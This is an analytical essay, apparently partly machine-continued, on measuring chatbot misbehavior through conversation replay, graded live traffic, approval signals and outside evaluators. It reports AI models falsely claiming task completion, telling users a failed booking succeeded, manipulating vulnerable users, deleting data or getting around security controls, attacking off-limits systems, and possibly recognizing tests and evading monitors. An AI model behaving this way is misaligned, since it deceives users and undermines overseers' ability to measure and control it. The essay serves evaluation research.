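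Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat and live rates on a logarithmic scale. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a new model's failure rate has fallen by a third. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one, even though the conversations were at least a year and a half old.

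WildChat was much less reliable for six categories that OpenAI associates with agents, where the errors were about 37 times larger on average. A few very large errors probably dominate that average, since nearly all predictions were within a factor of 11. But the six categories include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, so the failures closest to hallucination are among those WildChat is least reliable for.

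WildChat's main advantage is that researchers can give the same conversations to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 conversations. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to reveal serious misalignment. The rankings of these eleven models on the two tests were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

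Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether the two methods agree because both detect a tendency toward serious misalignment or because both mostly reflect ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up or follows instructions badly. They also inferred some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. An OpenAI model acting as judge might favor other OpenAI models. Repeating the test with o3 gave nearly the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out that bias because OpenAI also made o3.

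Nobody has compared the WildChat rates of models from companies other than OpenAI with their live rates. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may predict OpenAI's live rates better than Anthropic's or Google's. Those companies could run the same comparison on their own traffic and publish only the error, keeping the conversations private.

### Replay in later system cards

OpenAI now uses replay in its safety reports, but has published few checks of the forecasts.

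| System card (2026) | Conversations replayed | Main forecast | Published check of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | ChatGPT | Rates for disallowed content | The June study |
| GPT-5.5, April | ChatGPT and staff coding | Coding slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | ChatGPT and staff coding | More severe misbehavior in coding than GPT-5.5 | Similar rise in staff use |
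| GPT-6 Astra, September | Staff coding | 53% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | Staff coding | 36% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

OpenAI introduced replay as a pilot in the GPT-5.4 card. In the next card, it still called the method experimental, warned of significant biases, and forecast that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the harassment policy. Three months later, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with live rates because it had changed the replay system too much in the meantime. It promised to prioritize such checks in future.

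This is a serious gap, since being able to check a forecast is one of replay's main advantages over other tests. It also makes forecasts from different cards hard to compare. The harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it replayed both models with the new system, so most of the apparent improvement must come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

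The GPT-5.6 card handles environment errors better. It compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims of having completed a task. It found no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two would pass that test by chance even if nothing had changed, so the smaller changes deserve some doubt.

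The card also reports how well replay reproduced GPT-5.5's live rates on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. OpenAI considers most of the disallowed content errors consistent with chance, but says several of the misaligned behavior errors are too large to be explained by chance.

For coding, replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions, such as deleting data without asking or getting around security controls, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* attributes many of the card's observations about the model's overreach to replay. This is the best evidence so far that replay works for agents, though some of the replayed tasks came from staff use of a near-final version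 of GPT-5.6 Sol and so would have matched its later use unusually well.

In September, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue the same 54,218 staff coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 4,000 such comparisons. In the later comparison, on 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66, a gap that chance would produce about 3% of the time. But compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra searched for credentials more often, and GPT-6 Sol had more flags for moving data where it shouldn't go.

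The Astra result calls for caution because the model may have recognized that it was being tested. In ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 had shown about as little evaluation awareness in replay as in real use. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags, so awareness stated in its reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

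The monitor may also have missed more cases in Astra, whose written reasoning is less revealing. If it caught severe cases in Astra only 47% as often as in GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models would have had the same true rate of severe cases. The simulated tools were somewhat less convincing than in the original study, fooling the judge 42.6% of the time, although OpenAI was by then using a more capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

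The GPT-5.6 card includes forecasts for ChatGPT conversations, but the Astra card's safety and alignment sections contain none like them. OpenAI cautions that the coding results are better evidence of risks inside the company than of risks in public use, because its staff give the models different work than the public does.

### Reactions, new uses and rare harms

Replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond. If OpenAI had run the April 2025 GPT-4o update on past conversations and graded the replies for sycophancy, it might have seen the rise in flattery before release. It would not have learned that users would return more often, or that some would complain loudly within hours. Replay also mostly misses harms that build up over weeks of use, such as dependence on a chatbot.

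Old conversations also can't include uses that a new model makes possible. Suppose existing kinds of conversation fail 0.1% of the time, and a new feature attracts conversations that make up 5% of traffic and fail 1% of the time. The live rate will be 0.145%, but replay will forecast 0.1%, no matter how many old conversations the developer samples.

Sample size is the main obstacle to measuring very rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A random sample of 200,000 messages would have about a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs at exactly that rate.

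Some severe failures also occur in situations that are rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI traces the incident to unusually difficult hacking problems. Replaying a random sample of everyday coding tasks would have been a poor way to predict it. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest of those problems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked off-limits systems 55% of the time in that test.

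OpenAI says that replay could forecast any property of a model's behavior in use. Sycophancy should be common enough to forecast this way. If about half a percent of replies were sycophantic, close to the share of Claude conversations in which Anthropic found it, 200,000 replays would contain about a thousand examples. The forecast would need a grader that works when users tell only one side of a story, and a check after release of whether the predicted rate held once users were talking to the new model.

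## Which measurement should decide training and release

A developer about to replace a chatbot's model may have scores on hard prompts, a replay forecast, results from a small A/B test and the impressions of expert testers. If these conflict, which one to trust depends on the decision. Evidence that is good enough to decide whether to release a model can be misleading as a training reward, and decisions about rolling a model back or describing it to the public may also require different evidence.

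| Decision | Offline tests | Graded live prevalence | Approval signals | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to reward in training | Useful, if the developer keeps other tests out of training | Useful source of ordinary conversations, but the model may learn what the grader misses | Risky as a main reward | Needed to write the standard that graders apply |
| Whether to release | Best for rare, severe failures | Best for common failures, once a small trial has begun | Shows whether people want the model | Good at noticing new problems, poor at measuring them |
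| Whether to roll back | Can confirm a suspected fault | Best measure of the fault's size | Fast alarm | Needed to interpret complaints |
| What to tell the public | Supports comparisons on hard cases | Supports claims about what users experience | Supports claims about popularity only | Helps explain how severe a failure is |

### The case for each kind of evidence

The best argument for approval signals is that users know why they needed a reply. In standard training from human feedback, paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that these annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. Approval is also linked to lasting use. Meta chatbot users whose first-day share of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy chatbots probably both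 react more and return more.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users lost a tool their work depended on, while others were personally attached to GPT-4o. One wrote, in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, that it had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back.

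A sycophancy score would not have measured what that user valued. The backlash is good evidence that removing a model abruptly hurts people who rely on it, but weaker evidence that the model's replies were good for them. Someone whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged might miss it just as much. In April, by contrast, users had objected to GPT-4o's flattery.

The alternative is a fixed standard that applies even when users like a model. OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage sycophancy. After the GPT-4o update, the company committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to acting on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

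A fixed standard can cover harms that users can't see, such as believing a false claim. But the company writes the standard and may be wrong about what people need. For example, some replies that count as socially sycophantic on ELEPHANT are merely tactful.

Standards and approval can work together if the standards set limits and approval decides among the models that stay within them:

$$\text{choose the model } m \text{ that maximizes } A(m), \quad \text{subject to } r_k(m) \le c_k \text{ for every behavior } k,$$

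where *A* is approval, $r_k$ is the rate of a bad behavior and $c_k$ is the highest rate the company will accept. This differs from adding approval and safety scores together, because in a sum, enough approval can make up for any amount of sycophancy. Han's group suggest something similar for training, in which predicted Love reactions would count only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

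The main argument for using live prevalence is that it measures how many people a failure reaches, which neither approval nor a written standard does. If a chatbot has 500 million conversations a day and sycophancy rises from 1.0% to 1.1% of them, 500,000 more conversations a day are sycophantic. A company that looked only at hard prompts could miss this increase. But a company can measure live prevalence only after real people have received the bad replies.

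That drawback is decisive for rare, severe failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen 50 times a day in this product, but random samples would usually miss it, so OpenAI recommends conventional tests over replay for such failures. Decisions should therefore depend mostly on prevalence for everyday sycophancy and hallucination, which are common enough to measure that way, and hard tests should be able to block a release by themselves when the possible harm is severe.

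### When a measurement becomes a training target

A score that works well for comparing models can stop working once a developer trains on it. Write a reply's score as

$$M = V + B,$$

where *V* is its real value to the user and *B* is the measurement's error, such as the extra approval that flattery earns. If *V* and *B* are independent and normally distributed around zero, then among replies with score *m*, the average real value is

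$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_B^2}\, m.$$

If true quality and measurement error vary equally across versions of a model, then on average only half of any gain in the score is real. Choosing versions by their scores can make a test a target even if the developer never trains on it. If a company picks the top scorer among 20 equally good versions on a test with a standard error of one percentage point, the winner's score will be, on average, about 1.9 points above its true score.

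Training on a measurement can do more damage than selecting with it, because the model can learn to write replies that raise the score only by increasing the measurement's error. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction, which helps explain why the trained chatbot kept saying goodbye. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the reward model's training data, but this barely helped.

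Meta ran into the problem again with chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions that the company optimized for engagement. Meta's reward models scored the 12th version's replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In the live A/B test, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the traffic the reward model was based on. It now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

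Nie and colleagues also tried predicting several user signals, including whether the person would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only that prediction and predicted thumbs-up ratings, and used them only to select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning. Their main reward came from trained annotators, but they ranked replies by how engaging they were. The main reply characteristics Meta monitored included preachiness and needless refusals but not sycophancy, so higher engagement in these tests is no evidence that the characters gave better advice.

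Earlier experiments with simulated users showed that the outcome could be much worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. For instance, simulated users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned that a flight-booking tool had failed, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

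In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This pattern is hard to see in any average, because a model that encouraged harm in half of its conversations with the vulnerable 2% would do so in only 1% of conversations overall. An offline test would miss it entirely unless the simulated users showed the same signs of vulnerability.

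Adding safety data to the training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out problematic conversations with a model judge helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Developers can't rely on standard sycophancy tests to detect this behavior, since the manipulative models often scored no worse on them than before. The results don't show how often such manipulation would occur in a real product, because language models gave the ratings and the vulnerable users' descriptions strongly hinted that they were gullible.

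Removing user ratings from training would probably not eliminate sycophancy, however. *Position* (2026) attributes sycophancy to preference labels that reward affirmation, which teach models to confuse emotional support with agreement. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy across every saved version of models with fully public training pipelines, and found that it arose mainly before preference training, during the initial training on large amounts of text and the next stage, in which models imitate example answers. The two explanations are compatible if the early stages create the tendency and approval-based rewards can strengthen it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update fits this, since OpenAI added the new reward to a model that was already in use.

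For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded low sycophancy scores on conversations like those in production. This is better than rewarding thumbs-up ratings, because a grader can mark down a reply that the user would have loved. But the scores can still become less reliable once the model is trained on them. If a hypothetical grader caught 90% of obvious flattery but only 20% of subtle flattery, training could improve the model's score by making its flattery subtler.

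| | Obvious flattery | Subtle flattery | True rate | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| After training | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.95% |

The flagged rate falls by two thirds, but the true rate falls by only a quarter. If the developer uses the same grader for training, offline tests and live traffic, the offline and live results will agree closely and both will be wrong. The developer therefore needs a second grader and a second set of conversations, neither of which it ever uses in training, along with human labels for a random sample of replies. User feedback is still useful for finding conversations to test.

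### Deciding on a release when self-harm results conflict

GPT-5.6 Sol gave more bad replies than its predecessor in simulated self-harm conversations (9.9% against 3.3%), but online experiments showed no increase. OpenAI released the model and said it would continue monitoring.

The 2026 experiments deserved more weight than the A/B test of the GPT-4o update because they tested for bad replies, whereas the earlier test measured approval. That distinguishes this case from the situation described in OpenAI's 2025 commitment, although both involve a worse proxy measurement and good A/B results. A new offline test for users under 18 was also reassuring, as its self-harm score did not change significantly (from 0.977 to 0.987).

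The value of the online result depends on the chance *D* that the experiments would have detected a real rise. Let *p* be the probability the company gave to a real rise before seeing the result. At the usual significance level, an experiment without a real rise has a 97.5% chance of showing no significant increase, so the probability afterward is

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-D)}{p\,(1-D) + 0.975\,(1-p)}.$$

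If the company initially thought a rise was 50% likely and its experiments had only a 10% chance of detecting one, seeing no increase would lower its estimate to 48%. With a 90% chance of detection, the estimate would fall to 9%. OpenAI did not publish the chance of detection, *D*.

Suppose the experiments were weak, so that the probability is still about 50%. The costs of waiting and releasing can then be compared using some invented numbers:

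- The product has 500 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 resembles the simulated self-harm conversations. If the simulations are right, the new model gives about 3,300 more bad replies a day. If they are wrong, it gives no more than the old one.
- The new model also prevents 30,000 harmful factual errors a day, such as wrong advice about medicines.
- A bad self-harm reply is *w* times as harmful as one of those errors.

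Releasing immediately is better than simply waiting if 0.5 × 3,300 × *w* is less than 30,000, so *w* must be below about 18. The company could also run a three-day trial, giving 1% of users the new model and comparing them with another 1% who keep the old one. The table shows the expected net benefit of each choice over two weeks, in harmful errors prevented. It assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that the company then releases the model only if self-harm replies have not become worse.

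| Harm of a bad self-harm reply (*w*) | Release now | Wait two weeks | Three-day trial, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors | 189,000 | 0 | 165,000 |
| 50 errors | −735,000 | 0 | 163,000 |
| 100 errors | −1,890,000 | 0 | 161,000 |

Releasing now beats the trial only if *w* is below about 11. Waiting without measuring anything is never the best choice, because it delays the improvements for users and leaves the company just as uncertain. Most people would probably consider encouraging someone to harm themselves far worse than eleven wrong answers about medicine, and in that case the company should run the trial.

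The trial would look only at self-harm conversations, about 500 a day in each group. With one reply graded from each conversation, the company would expect about 50 bad replies from the new model on the first day if the simulations were right, and about 17 if they were wrong. It could therefore stop after a day if the rise was as large as the simulations suggested. Over three days, it would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise a third as large.

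Even so, if the simulations are right, the trial would give about 33 additional bad replies a day to people who may be in crisis. The company could reduce this risk through replay, by having both models answer 1,500 real messages from recent self-harm conversations and asking clinicians to grade the replies. If the new model did clearly worse, the company would have reason to hold the release without exposing any users to it. A good result would not be enough by itself, because replay tests one reply at a time and the simulations test for failures that develop over a long conversation. But it would make a small live trial easier to justify.

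### Rolling back and reporting results

A company needs less evidence to roll back a model soon after launch than to release one, if it trusts the previous model. OpenAI was right to withdraw the GPT-4o update after only a few days, because a false alarm would have done little harm and the company could have released the update again after grading more replies.

Rolling back a model is more disruptive once people rely on it. Platformer recommends giving users at least several months' notice before removing a model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. A sycophantic model would keep giving bad advice during those months, so a company may do better to correct the behavior through the system prompt while people adjust. This is another reason to measure sycophancy in the first few days, before people rely on the model.

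Public claims need the most detail, since readers can't examine the data. Hard-prompt scores support a claim that one model handles difficult cases better than another, if both were tested on the same version of the prompts. A claim that users encounter less sycophancy needs a rate measured by grading live traffic, reported with its unit, its dates, the traffic it excludes and the grader's accuracy. A claim that sycophancy has not increased also needs a margin of error.

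The public also can't tell from system cards how often OpenAI's launch-blocking commitment has made a difference, because the cards describe models that the company released. OpenAI could report how many candidates it rejected for their behavior, and on what kind of evidence, without revealing much about the models.

### Who can check the numbers

Almost all the live rates that companies publish come from their own measurements. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators deeper access, but mostly for other purposes.

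Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of this arrangement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this redaction, so readers at least know that they can't check most of that evidence.

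OpenAI announced its own program in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first assessments focus on models during training and use inside the company, according to the announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. For example, Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

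Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to disagreements between offline tests and live measurements. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff will see unreleased tests, models' raw reasoning, and transcripts from training and evaluation runs. The agreed access does not include users' conversations, so they may find that a test is poorly designed but can't easily establish whether its results match live behavior.

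OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce further access, may request redactions, and does not allow it to publish results about internal-only models. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends continuous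 assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Its priorities are also internal: how companies monitor and restrict their own AI agents, and whether models are aligned.

To let an outside evaluator check a live rate, the company could allow the evaluator to choose a random sample of conversations, run an independent grader on it inside the company's systems and export only the counts. People would still have to read some conversations to measure the grader's errors. Companies can delete names and account details first, but a detailed story about a marriage or an illness may still identify someone. Replaying public conversations avoids this problem but gives less accurate forecasts.

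Users who let a company use their conversations to improve its models may not expect an outside auditor to read those conversations, so companies should mention auditing separately when they ask for consent.

Getting consent for experiments is difficult because asking for it changes who takes part. Meta's tests of its characters assigned eligible users at random, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it might add an opt-in trial phase for some launches. Volunteers can describe problems that a rating button would miss, but they are probably more enthusiastic and technically minded than other users, so the model's failure rate with them is a poor estimate of its failure rate with all users.

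Randomly assigning users to a new model without their individual consent seems acceptable when the only difference is a small change in tone. It is harder to defend when the company already has evidence that the new model handles self-harm worse. The company could exclude people who appear to be in crisis from the trial, but then it would learn nothing about how the model responds to them until it released the model to everyone.
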